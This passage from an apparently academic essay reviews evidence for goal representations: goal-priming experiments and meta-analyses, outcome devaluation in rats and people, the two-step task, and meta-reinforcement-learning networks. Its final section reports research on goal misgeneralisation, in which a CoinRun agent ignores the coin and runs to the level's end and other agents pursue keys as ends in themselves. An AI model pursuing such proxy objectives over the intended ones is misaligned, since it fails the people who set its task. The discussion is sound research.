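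If achievement words made people pay closer attention to feedback, they would have the same effect as the larger penalty. The card test also offers only three rules, all of which people discover early. It shows that people can return to a known alternative, but it does not require them to invent a new way to reach a goal.

Eitam, Hassin and Schul (2008), in *Nonconscious Goal Pursuit in Novel Environments*, used two tasks in which people gradually learn the structure of an unfamiliar environment without trying to. In both, people primed with achievement learned more. They could not have been replaying an old routine, since the environments were new to them. This counts against the view that unconscious goal pursuit can only reproduce learned actions. But the better learning could come from closer attention, and learning the structure of an environment is different from using it to reach a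 chosen outcome. Such learning gives a person part of a world model, which they could then use to pursue any goal.

### The rival account

On the rival account, a prime activates a concept, which makes related behaviour more likely without any goal. In a 1996 experiment, 34 students unscrambled sentences and then had to fetch an experimenter who was busy talking to someone. Those whose sentences contained words about rudeness were more likely to interrupt. They may have done so without any goal of being rude, because thinking of rudeness made interrupting come to mind more readily, just as the word "doctor" helps people recognise the word "nurse".

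Concepts may also change how people see a task. Someone who has been reading about winning may treat a word puzzle as a test of ability and expect to do well, and that expectation alone may make them work longer. In experiments with a game of pure chance, achievement primes made people expect better results, an effect that their reported motivation could not explain. Engeser and Baumann (2014) found that achievement primes did not reliably raise implicit achievement motivation, a lasting and largely unconscious concern with doing well, but did affect people's explicit motivation and the outcomes they expected.

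Discover's *Social Priming* describes six gambling experiments that fit the rival account well. On each trial, volunteers saw two playing cards and chose whether to bet or pass. Just before the choice, a word such as "gamble" or "stay" appeared for about a third of a second. The word shifted their choices in all six experiments, even though it gave no information about who would win. The prime named one of the two available responses, so it could have favoured that response directly, and volunteers did not have to work out how to achieve a goal.

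### Seven marks of an active goal

*Seven principles of goal activation* offers these criteria for settling such disputes:

1. Value: a prime should have more effect on people who value the outcome.
2. Decline after attainment: the effect should drop once people have reached the goal.
3. A gradient with distance: motivation should change as people get closer to the goal.
4. Expectancy multiplied by value: motivation should be proportional to the product of how likely people think success is and how much they want it.
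5. Inhibition of conflicting goals: goals that compete with the active one should become less accessible.
6. Self-control: people should resist temptations that would distract them from the goal.
7. Equifinality and multifinality: people should accept substitute means to the goal, and their choice of means should take account of other goals that a means also serves.

The fourth and most exact principle is that motivation is proportional to expectancy (the perceived chance of success) multiplied by value. Someone who thinks success is impossible should make no effort, however much they want it, and doubling the value should add twice as much motivation at an expectancy of 0.8 as at 0.4. There is no reason to expect a word association to follow this pattern.

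The seventh principle is closest to the flexibility in dispute. Priming someone with the word "quiet" might make them whisper just by activating the concept. If it activated a goal of having quiet, they should also become more likely to close a window, unplug a radio or leave the room, and once one of these had worked, they should lose interest in the others.

The experiments tested only a few of the principles. The prime's effect grew over five minutes, and participants returned to an interrupted task. Both results suggest that an unfulfilled goal stays active, as the second principle says, but they don't show that a fulfilled one fades, which is the other half of that principle. Choosing a dull word task over cartoons resembles self-control. The card-sorting study is relevant to equifinality because participants had to drop one means and take up another. None of the experiments varied how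 much people valued success or how likely they thought it was, and none measured whether competing goals became less accessible.

Some of the principles are also hard to apply. *Expectancy, value and psychological distance* (2008) proposes that motivation does not always rise as people approach a goal, because distance can affect expectancy and value differently. A runner may grow more confident near the finish but care less about winning. An experimenter who finds no rise in effort therefore can't conclude that no goal was active without first working out how expectancy and value should have changed.

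### Failed replications

Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated two of the original experiments as closely as they could. With 98 participants, they found no effect of achievement words, and average performance was slightly worse with the words than without them. They then added the five-minute delay that had strengthened the effect in 2001 and again found no effect, this time with 66 participants. FORRT's page on *The automated will*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the original study and records it as failed. However, Engeser and Baumann cite three other papers that also found better performance after achievement words.

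The two failures are weaker evidence than they may seem, because both experiments were small. If achievement words raise performance by about a third of a standard deviation, an experiment with two groups of 49 would reach statistical significance only about 40% of the time, and one with two groups of 33 less than 30% of the time. The chance that both would miss the effect is more than 40%. An experiment would need about 260 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

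The same calculation casts doubt on the original results. An experiment with 78 people would detect an effect of that size only about one time in three. A run of successes from experiments that small suggests that the true effect is larger, that the researchers were lucky, or that less successful experiments went unpublished.

Other well-known priming results failed to replicate around the same time. In 2012, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman warned priming researchers that their field had become "the poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research".

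### Two meta-analyses

*From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis, combined 352 effects from 133 published and unpublished studies into one estimate. Each study had shown people words linked to an action or goal, included a control group and measured actual behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.35, where d is the difference between the means of the primed and control groups divided by the standard deviation. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen primed person has about a 60% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person from the control group.

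Weingarten and colleagues also tested predictions from three of the seven principles. They found that priming had larger effects in conditions where people valued the primed behaviour or goal more. They also looked at what people did between the prime and the test, because a task at which people could achieve something should satisfy an achievement goal, while an unrelated task should leave it active. They found some evidence that the effects lasted over time, as the effects of an unsatisfied goal should. But they found no evidence that the effects depended on how easy the goal was to achieve, which goes against the prediction that motivation depends on expectancy multiplied by value.

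In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed a larger set of 862 effects from 351 studies. They compared behavioural primes, such as "achieve" or "go", with nonbehavioural primes, such as "church" or a picture of banknotes, which suggest no particular action. The average effect was d = 0.37, about the same for both kinds of prime. They called this effect moderate, although Weingarten and colleagues had called a nearly identical one small.

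The similar averages favour the rival account. A banknote does not name an outcome to pursue, so if it affects behaviour as much as the word "achieve" does, associations between concepts may explain much of the effect in both cases. However, Dai and colleagues found that lowering the value of a behaviour weakened the effect of behavioural primes but not of nonbehavioural ones. They concluded that both kinds of prime work through associations, and that behavioural primes may also give goals more control over the result.

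### Publication bias

An average of published results can mislead if researchers and journals favour positive findings. In an experiment with two groups of 40, an effect has to reach about d = 0.45 to be statistically significant. If achievement words had no effect and only significant results in the expected direction were published, the published average would still be above 0.45.

Weingarten and colleagues judged that publication bias had raised their estimate only slightly. One of their methods, trim-and-fill, plots each study's effect against its precision and adds hypothetical missing studies until the plot is symmetrical. Another, the p-curve, examines the distribution of significant p-values, because real effects produce many p-values far below the usual threshold of 0.05 and chance findings do not. The psychologist Daniël Lakens objected that their "bias detection is not state of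 the art".

Dai and colleagues used newer methods to check for publication bias. In one, they assumed that significant results are more likely to be published than others, and recalculated the average effect for different strengths of this preference. In another, they calculated how strong the preference would have to be to explain the whole effect. Their estimate stayed stable under these adjustments, which makes it less likely that missing studies account for the whole effect. But such methods deal less well with choices made within a study. If a researcher measures five kinds of behaviour and reports only the one that changed, the result is misleading even if every study is published.

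Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data, guards against both problems. Dai and colleagues report only one comparison between preregistered studies and others. It comes from an earlier meta-analysis of money priming, which found an average of d = 0.31 across 246 effects, close to the figures for goal words. The effect was significant in published and unpublished reports, but not in preregistered ones.

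In 2018, 23 laboratories ran a much larger preregistered test of another form of priming. They repeated an experiment in which people who had imagined a professor later answered more general-knowledge questions correctly than people who had imagined a football hooligan. Across more than 4,000 participants, the two groups' scores differed by well under one percentage point. These results do not directly refute the achievement experiments, because neither money nor professors are goals, but they show that an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation, or a famous original finding, can disappear under stricter methods.

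### Whether the effects are real

The evidence for goal priming is stronger for some claims than for others. Six gambling experiments consistently found that a word shown just before a choice can affect that choice, which makes this claim hard to doubt. The claim that achievement words make people work harder several minutes later is less certain. Many studies support it, but most were too small to be reliable on their own, and two direct replications, also small, failed to find the effect. These results are consistent with either a real effect somewhat smaller than the published average or an effect close to zero.

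The results most relevant to goal pursuit have less support than the overall averages suggest. Both meta-analyses pool many kinds of outcome, including test scores, food eaten and products chosen, so we can't use their averages to confirm that primed people keep working after a stop signal or adapt faster to a new sorting rule. The evidence for flexibility comes from only a handful of experiments. A single large preregistered experiment would test these claims better than another average of the older studies.

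### Whether real effects would show a distinct goal representation

Even if the original findings were all correct, they would fit two kinds of internal state. The prime might activate a distinct goal representation that leads the person to use whatever means are available and stays active until they succeed. Or, as in Custers and Aarts's theory, it might activate an ordinary concept of achievement that motivates the person because it is associated with reward.

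Most of the tests don't distinguish between activating a goal and activating a concept associated with reward. Such a concept should have more effect when people value the outcome more, so the results on value fit both explanations. Persistence is a little harder to explain by the concept alone, but an attractive idea may stay in mind longer than a dull one. The most useful evidence would come from what people do after they succeed. If their extra effort stopped once they had solved an easy puzzle, but they still recognised words such as "win" just as easily, the goal would have ended while the concept stayed active.

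The experiments are even weaker evidence on whether a goal is explicit in the sense that it can be changed on its own. In most of them, the prime made people work harder at a task the experimenter had already set, which is like making a boiler burn harder without changing the thermostat setting. The cooperation experiment came closer to testing this, because the prime changed what people tried to bring about.

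In a stronger experiment, everyone would play the same unfamiliar game, in which they could either collect coins for themselves or rescue a partner. They would learn the map before seeing any primes. The experimenter would then prime one outcome, close the usual routes and see whether players found new ways to reach that outcome and not the other. If they did, and knew the map equally well whichever prime they had seen, the prime would have redirected their behaviour without changing what they knew. A concept with motivational force could pass this test only if it helped to select unpractised actions that led to the outcome, in which case it would meet the definition of a goal representation.

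## Evidence from changing what an outcome is worth

Outcome devaluation removes the reason for pursuing a goal, whereas priming is meant to activate one. Experimenters developed devaluation with rats, which can't say what they want, and later adapted it for people.

### The belief and desire criteria

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may want the food and know how to get it. Alternatively, past food may only have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing it. Psychologists call behaviour that depends on such a link a *habit*. A rat with this habit would press whenever it saw the lever, and no representation of food would control its pressing.

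Heyes and Dickinson (1990) argued that researchers need experimental evidence before they explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire. They proposed two criteria, which *GOALIATH* restates. The animal must show that it knows how its action is related to the outcome (the *belief criterion*) and that it in some way wants the outcome (the *desire criterion*).

*Contingency degradation* tests for the belief. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical experiment, in which an animal first learns to press a lever for a pellet, and the experimenter then delivers pellets whether or not it presses. Suppose a rat used to get a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it pressed and in none of the others. Pressing raised its chance of food by

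0.10 − 0 = 0.10

If free pellets also arrive in 10% of the seconds without a press, pressing no longer raises the chance of food (0.10 − 0.10 = 0). Food still follows pressing as often as before, so a simple habit should persist. An animal that has learned what its action achieves should press less, and in experiments animals do press less.

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal acts out of desire for an outcome, but to pass, the animal must also believe that its action produces that outcome. A rat that doesn't know the lever produces pellets has no reason to stop pressing it when pellets become disgusting. *Hierarchical Action Control* counts an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive to changes in both what the action causes and what the result is worth.

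### Adams and Dickinson's experiment

Adams and Dickinson developed the standard devaluation test. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe its three stages:

1. Training: hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Devaluation: away from the lever, the rats eat the pellets and then become ill, because the experimenter gives them lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
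3. Test: the rats return to the lever and can press it, but no pellets arrive.

The illness has to happen away from the lever, because if a rat felt sick after pressing, the sickness could weaken the habit directly, as a punishment. In the devaluation stage there is no lever, so the rat learns only that pellets make it ill. This can affect its later pressing only if something inside the rat connects pressing with pellets.

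A small model shows why the test has to take place without food. Let Q be the strength of a habit, and suppose that every press changes it by the rule

new Q = Q + 0.1 × (r − Q)

where r is 1 if the press produces a pellet that the rat likes, 0 if it produces nothing and −1 if it produces a pellet that disgusts the rat. If Q starts at 0, it reaches 0.88 after 20 rewarded presses. The illness leaves it at 0.88, because the rat isn't pressing at the time. If the lever still delivered pellets during the test, five presses would reduce Q to about 0.11, and even a rat with a pure habit would soon stop. Without pellets, five presses reduce it only to 0.52, and they do so equally in rats that became ill and in rats that did not.

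A goal-directed rat works out the value of pressing when it is about to act:

value of pressing = chance that pressing produces a pellet × current value of a pellet

This was 1 × 1 = 1 during training and falls to 1 × 0 = 0 once pellets are worthless. The goal-directed rat should therefore press less than a healthy control rat from the start of the test, while a rat pressing out of habit should press as much as the control.

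Illness might also make a rat sluggish or make it dislike the whole box. To rule this out, experimenters can teach each animal two actions for two foods, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar water, and then devalue only one food. Sluggishness or dislike of the box would reduce both actions equally. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) uses a different control. Before each test, mice that had learned to press a lever for one flavour of liquid food had 45 minutes to fill up on either that flavour or another. After limited training, they pressed less when they had filled up on the flavour the lever used to deliver.

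Moderately trained rats also press less for a devalued food than for one they still like. A history of rewarded presses can't explain this, because that history is the same for both foods. The rat must have some internal state that stands for the particular food and influences whether it presses. This is stronger evidence than showing that the rat expects food, because the state helps determine whether the rat acts at all, unlike the expected result in Castelfranchi's anticipatory classifier.

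Hommel thinks that even the belief and desire criteria may assume more than necessary. His own theory could explain devaluation if hunger stopped activating the code for that food, so that the record of lever pressing no longer matched what the rat needed. Devaluation is therefore evidence for a goal representation in the broad sense, which includes such codes, but not for a single goal stored in its own place. In *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014) accept that goal-directed action requires goal representations, but they argue that it depends on several brain areas working together and that the brain has no central "goal nucleus".

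### Overtraining in rats

Dickinson and colleagues also found that rats with extensive training kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. The usual explanation is that two systems learn at the same time. One selects actions by their expected outcomes. The other links actions to situations and grows stronger with repetition until it controls the animal's behavior. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes the animal at that point as acting "without the goal in memory".

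An overtrained rat and a moderately trained rat may behave identically while they still want the food. Both press quickly and keep pressing when a pellet is slow to arrive. Efficient, persistent behaviour can therefore start under the control of a goal representation and later continue without it, and an observer would not notice the change until the outcome lost its value.

Later experiments complicate this account. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found that rats were sensitive to devaluation after 16 training sessions and insensitive after 31, as expected, but other rats were also insensitive after only 2 or 8 sessions. Such brief training can hardly have formed an entrenched habit, and these rats may not yet have learned exactly what the lever did. Overtraining doesn't always produce insensitivity either. De Wit and colleagues cite experiments in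 which rats that could choose between two actions during training remained goal-directed however long the training lasted. Rats that stop pressing after devaluation therefore provide good evidence of a goal representation, but continued pressing may have several explanations.

### Five failed attempts to create habits in people

If the same shift happens in people, longer training should make them less sensitive to devaluation. When de Wit and colleagues published their paper, only one experiment had found this, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009 with 31 participants. Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the effect:

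| What people learned to do | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press keys to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press keys for M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
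| Press keys for M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In the first experiment, a white rectangle on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side, and pressing the pedal on the same side prevented it. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants it would receive no more shocks. Responses to the warning for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other. People who had practiced for 33 trials per warning were not reliably less selective in this way than people who had practiced for two.

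In the coin experiment, a pretend stock-market crash made some coins subtract points instead of adding them. Participants had only a second to respond to each picture, which should have made habits harder to suppress, but they did equally well with pictures they had practised for one day and for three. The last two experiments closely followed Tricomi and colleagues' procedure, in which participants ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. Again, longer training made no reliable difference. In each of the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training length had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation as if it had one.

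The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of practice, but the direction was inconsistent. Participants with the most practice were, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than those with an intermediate amount.

These failures don't show that people lack habits. Participants did make some responses for worthless outcomes, especially in the snack experiments. Three days may also be too short to form a habit, since a diary study found that new everyday habits took 66 days to form on average, with a range of 18 to 254. Or the habits may have formed, but healthy people could easily override them. Tricomi and colleagues tested people inside a noisy brain scanner, where stress might have made habits harder to override.

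De Wit and colleagues point out that a devaluation test measures the balance between habit and goal-directed control, so it can't distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control when someone keeps responding. The devaluation may also have been too weak. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers can then mistake goal-directed actions for habits. For example, a person who still wants a few crisps after eating a large bowl of them has a good reason to keep pressing. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used the other test, contingency degradation, in a version where responding prevented the reward, and it did not detect habits either.

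The human results are mixed evidence for goal representations. People adjusted to an outcome's new value after thousands of repetitions, as a goal representation would allow. But the experimenters usually told them which outcomes had lost value, and a participant who hears that a wrist is safe can decide to ignore the signals for it. The rats had no instructions, so their results are harder to explain this way.

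### The two-step task

Devaluation usually gives one result per animal, because the outcome's value changes only once. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced the *two-step task* in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. They designed it so that values change constantly, which lets researchers compare planning with habit over hundreds of choices.

A participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. These probabilities never change. Each screen has two symbols of its own, and the participant chooses one, which may win money. The chances of winning from these four symbols drift slowly and independently, staying between 25% and 75% in the usual version.

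The most informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly reaches the blue screen and wins. A person who simply repeats rewarded actions will be more likely to choose A again. A person who plans with a world model will realise that the blue screen has become more attractive and that B is the better way to get there. If V stands for the value of a screen, the planner calculates

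value of A = 0.7 × V(pink) + 0.3 × V(blue)

value of B = 0.3 × V(pink) + 0.7 × V(blue)

If both screens were worth 0.5 and the win raises V(blue) to 0.6, A is now worth 0.53 and B is worth 0.57, so the planner switches to B although A has just paid off. The two strategies favour these first choices on the next trial:

| What happened on the last trial | Repeating rewarded actions | Planning with a world model |
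|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Same choice | Same choice |
| Common transition, no win | Other choice | Other choice |
| Rare transition, win | Same choice | Other choice |
| Rare transition, no win | Other choice | Same choice |

Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 trials each and found signs of both strategies. A win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. They fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, and the median weights were 61% for learning directly from reward and 39% for planning.

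The task is related to devaluation because the values of the screens keep changing, and a planner takes each change into account when making the first choice. De Wit and colleagues report two studies in which people who planned more in this task were also more sensitive to devaluation, while the tendency to repeat rewarded actions was unrelated to that sensitivity. However, the final outcome is always money, which the participant always wants. The task therefore mainly tests for a world model that connects the first choice with the screens, and gives less direct evidence of a goal representation.

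### How simpler strategies can imitate planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that an agent can produce the planner's pattern without predicting where its choices lead. They began by noting that planning brought no advantage in the original task. A simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials and an agent that only repeated rewarded actions won on 55.8%, while random choices would win on 50%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* found the same. Animals have little incentive to plan in such a task, so researchers who study them tend to make the good and bad options more distinct.

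Akam and colleagues simulated a version of this kind. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, and each screen had a single option. One screen gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner now got a reward on 64.9% of trials and the simple agent on 59.4%. But the new design created two problems.

The first was a statistical artefact. Even the simple agent, which ignored transitions, seemed to take them into account when the researchers compared each trial with the next. When the agent already had a strong preference, it was more likely to choose the correct symbol. Correct choices led more often to common transitions with wins and rare transitions without wins. After these trials, the agent tended to repeat its choice because of its earlier preference, regardless of what had just happened. Researchers can correct for this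 by including a tendency to repeat correct choices in their analysis.

The second problem is harder to correct. An agent can treat the result of the last trial as a cue for the next choice, and so learn four rules:

- After a win on pink, choose A.
- After a win on blue, choose B.
- After no win on pink, choose B.
- After no win on blue, choose A.

These rules give the same choice as the planner in all four rows of the table. For example, an agent that chose A, landed on blue and won will switch to B. It switches because choosing B after a win on blue has been rewarded in the past, and it does so without calculating that B usually leads to blue. Akam and colleagues call this strategy *reward-as-cue*.

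Some arithmetic shows why an agent might learn it. Suppose pink is the good screen. If the agent lands on pink, it wins 80% of the time and then chooses A. If it lands on blue, it fails to win 80% of the time and again chooses A. Either way, it makes the better choice on 80% of trials. A wins with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and B with probability 0.32, so the agent's overall success rate is

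0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608

or about 61%, apart from brief losses when the screens swap. This beats the simple agent, and it requires only four fixed habits.

The reward-as-cue agent is fairly easy to detect because it considers only the last trial. A second agent, called *latent-state*, is harder to detect. It assumes that either pink or blue is currently the good screen and updates its estimate after each trial by Bayes' rule. If it starts undecided and wins once on blue, the probability that blue is good rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. A second win on blue raises it to 0.94, ignoring the small chance that the screens have swapped. If the agent then fails to win on blue, the probability drops back to 0.8 and the agent still prefers B, whereas the reward-as-cue agent would switch to A at once. The latent-state agent has learned to choose B whenever blue is probably good, so it never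 has to predict where B leads.

In the simulations, this agent won about as often as the planner, and the influence of earlier trials on its choices faded in the same gradual way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting detailed models to sessions of 10,000 trials, but experiments with people usually have only about 200, and real choices may come from a mixture of strategies.

The challenge is more serious for animal experiments than for most human ones, because animals often practise for much longer. Participants in most human studies know from the instructions how the task works, and they may not do enough trials to discover the shortcuts. One remedy is to change which screen each first choice usually leads to, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. The rule "after a win on blue, choose B" then fails whenever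 B stops leading to blue, while a planner can learn the new transitions and continue. An agent could still learn rules that cover both changes, but it would need a more complicated description of its situation.

These results weaken the inference from flexible behaviour to a represented goal, because an agent can switch from A to B at the right moment without choosing B as a means to an end. The reward-as-cue agent switches by following a fixed list of responses to cues, which are events from the previous trial instead of things it can see now. Fixed rules can therefore support more flexibility than a critic of stimulus–response theories might expect, if the stimuli include enough detail about what has happened.

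Adams and Dickinson's experiment is much less vulnerable to this objection. The shortcuts work because the same changes recur often enough for an agent to learn what to do after each one. A rat that becomes ill from its pellets for the first time has had no chance to learn a rule such as "after nausea, leave the lever alone". The first devaluation is therefore the most informative, because an animal that experienced many devaluations and their results might learn such rules.

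The same idea could improve the two-step task. Suppose the pink screen gave chocolate and the blue screen gave crisps, and a participant then ate chocolate until they were sick of it. A planner who knew which food each screen gave would start choosing B immediately. An agent with the four rules would still choose A after winning chocolate, because its rules only distinguish winning from not winning.

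### Planning learned from reward alone

Akam and colleagues wrote their imitators by hand. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, found that a neural network could learn the planner's pattern by itself. Their network was recurrent, meaning that activity at one moment feeds into the next, so it could carry information from trial to trial. At each step it received its current observation, last action and last reward. Over many episodes of the two-step task, a model-free procedure adjusted the network's weights, strengthening actions that led to more reward than expected.

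The researchers then froze the weights, so training could no longer change the network. It still adapted to wins and losses, and after a rare transition followed by a win, it tended to switch its first choice, as a planner would. This pattern appeared in eight separate training runs. The network also continuously estimated future reward, and its prediction errors closely matched those of a planner (r² = 0.89) and were almost unrelated to those of a model-free learner.

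In effect, a slow learning process that changed the network's weights had created a second one that worked within an episode, through changes in the network's activity. The second process relied on information about recent rewards. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), reported that performance fell to chance when the network did not receive the reward as an input. Wang and colleagues suggest that the brain may work similarly, with the dopamine system training the prefrontal cortex to become a learning system of its own.

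Knowing how a system was trained is therefore not enough to know how it chooses. Wang and colleagues' network was trained only on reward, but, at least in its behaviour, it does more than repeat what was rewarded. This somewhat weakens O'Reilly and colleagues' complaint that reward-based theories describe an organism that merely reacts to its history, because a history of reward can produce a system that responds to the structure of its task.

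Planner-like choices don't establish that the network is a planner either. The network may predict where each choice leads, or it may have learned something like the latent-state strategy. *Learning to reinforcement learn* acknowledges other interpretations and cites Akam and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also examined how several earlier trials influenced choices and found a pattern like the one in rats, which they say rules out one model-free alternative. But a latent-state agent produces a similar pattern over several trials. In a related task, where one of two targets gave a reward and the rewarded target sometimes switched, the network's activity did cluster by which target was currently good.

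Even if the network does plan, the experiment doesn't show that it has an explicit goal. Reward was always the same kind of number, so the aim of getting more of it could be built in, like the destination of a courier who only ever goes to the depot. To test for an explicit goal, researchers would have to give a network several distinct outcomes and change the value of one without retraining it. They can also use this design to test AI agents.

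### Current value, persistence and equifinality

An overtrained rat shows persistence, because it keeps pressing the lever when no food comes, and equifinality, because it can start from any corner of the box and press with either paw. It does both whether or not it still wants the food. Continued pressing during a devaluation test is evidence of a habit, although in other circumstances it might look like determination. Braitenberg's vehicle would also keep driving to its lamp if the lamp became hot enough to damage the vehicle, since neither of its wires carries information about heat.

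Devaluation tests only part of flexible pursuit. A rat that stops pressing has given up an action that no longer leads to anything it wants, but it hasn't had to invent a new one. Even in the two-action version, it switches to an action it has already practised.

Devaluation separates two explanations that fit persistence and equifinality equally well. A rat may press a lever because pressing led to good food in the past, or because it expects pressing to produce food that it wants now. If the food is paired with illness away from the lever, and the rat stops pressing before the lever has delivered any of the devalued food, its action must depend on the outcome's current value.

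## Evidence from the behaviour of AI systems

Researchers know every reward an AI agent received in training and can run the trained agent thousands of times in new conditions, neither of which is possible with a person. Even so, an agent's behaviour in training may not reveal which outcome it pursues.

### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels and learned to reach the coin reliably.

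The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, whereas an agent that had lost its skills would have died or got stuck. But the agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong outcome.

The agent's behaviour in training could not have revealed the problem, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent pursuing the coin would have acted the same way, and earned the same reward, as one trying to reach the right-hand end. The reward therefore did not favour pursuing the coin over moving right, which seems to have been easier to learn.

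A success rate alone can hide an agent's failure to pursue the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repeat of the experiment, the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent running to the end of a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. The trained agent ran right past the coin instead of seeking it out, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

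Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the agent's *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The coin made no clear difference to those estimates. The critic and the part that chose actions had therefore learned to track different things, which is hard to reconcile with a single goal representation guiding both.

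The agent showed only goal-like behaviour towards the coin. It is less clear whether it had a goal of moving right. It got through unfamiliar levels with different sequences of jumps, which is a form of equifinality, but a rule such as "keep going right and avoid whatever is in the way" could produce those sequences. The agent also ran through the wall, which suggests that it was following a direction and had no destination. Langosco and colleagues do not claim that it searched for ways to achieve an internal objective.

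Orseau and colleagues' agent-or-device calculation has been applied to simulated paths on a grid. A policy that always went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, the same as one that went to its new location. A policy that wandered at random until it hit a memorised path had a probability of only 0.07. The calculation can thus distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill, but it can't show whether the system represents the place it is heading for.

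Other agents failed in different ways. One learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, and the agent learned to pursue keys as an end in themselves. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

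More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere. An agent trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze needed more variation, and continued to rely on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

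### Inferring a goal from behaviour

A small calculation shows why more of the same evidence doesn't help. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and pursues either the coin or the right-hand end. Whichever it pursues, it makes the right move for that goal 95% of the time. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both hypotheses predict a move to the right with probability 0.95. Each observation then multiplies the odds between them by

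0.95 / 0.95 = 1

Even 100,000 observations leave the odds where they started. If an experimenter moves the coin to the left-hand end and the agent still goes right, the odds change by

0.95 / 0.05 = 19

in favour of the right-hand end. A second such trial raises this to 361. Two trials in a well-chosen environment are therefore worth more than any number in the original one.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring an agent's *reward function* from its behaviour. The reward function gives a number for how rewarding each state of the environment is. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes the ambiguity about the reward function that experiments can remove from the ambiguity they can't.

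Some ambiguity about an agent's rewards is only a matter of units. An agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four places will make the same choices as one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent that finds every place equally rewarding is a special case. No experiment can rule it out, because it has no reason to prefer any action and so could behave in any way.

Experiments can remove ambiguities like the one between the coin and the right-hand end. In another example, from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y that lies on one of the shortest routes. Changing the walls can reveal whether y matters to the agent. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, the experimenter also learns something about how much the agent values each.

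Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can decide where every action leads needs surprisingly few environments. The method has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst places. The agent chooses between pairs of places, and each round of choices halves the number of candidates. With 100 places, it takes 7 rounds to find the best and another 7 to find the worst.
2. Measure the others against them. In each remaining place, the agent can stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst place with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.

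If the worst place is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α. An agent that gambles when α is below 0.3 and stays when it is above 0.3 must value its current place at 0.7. Halving the range of possible values seven times determines a place's value to within 0.01. The experimenter can test every place in the same environment, so about 21 environments are enough for all 100 places.

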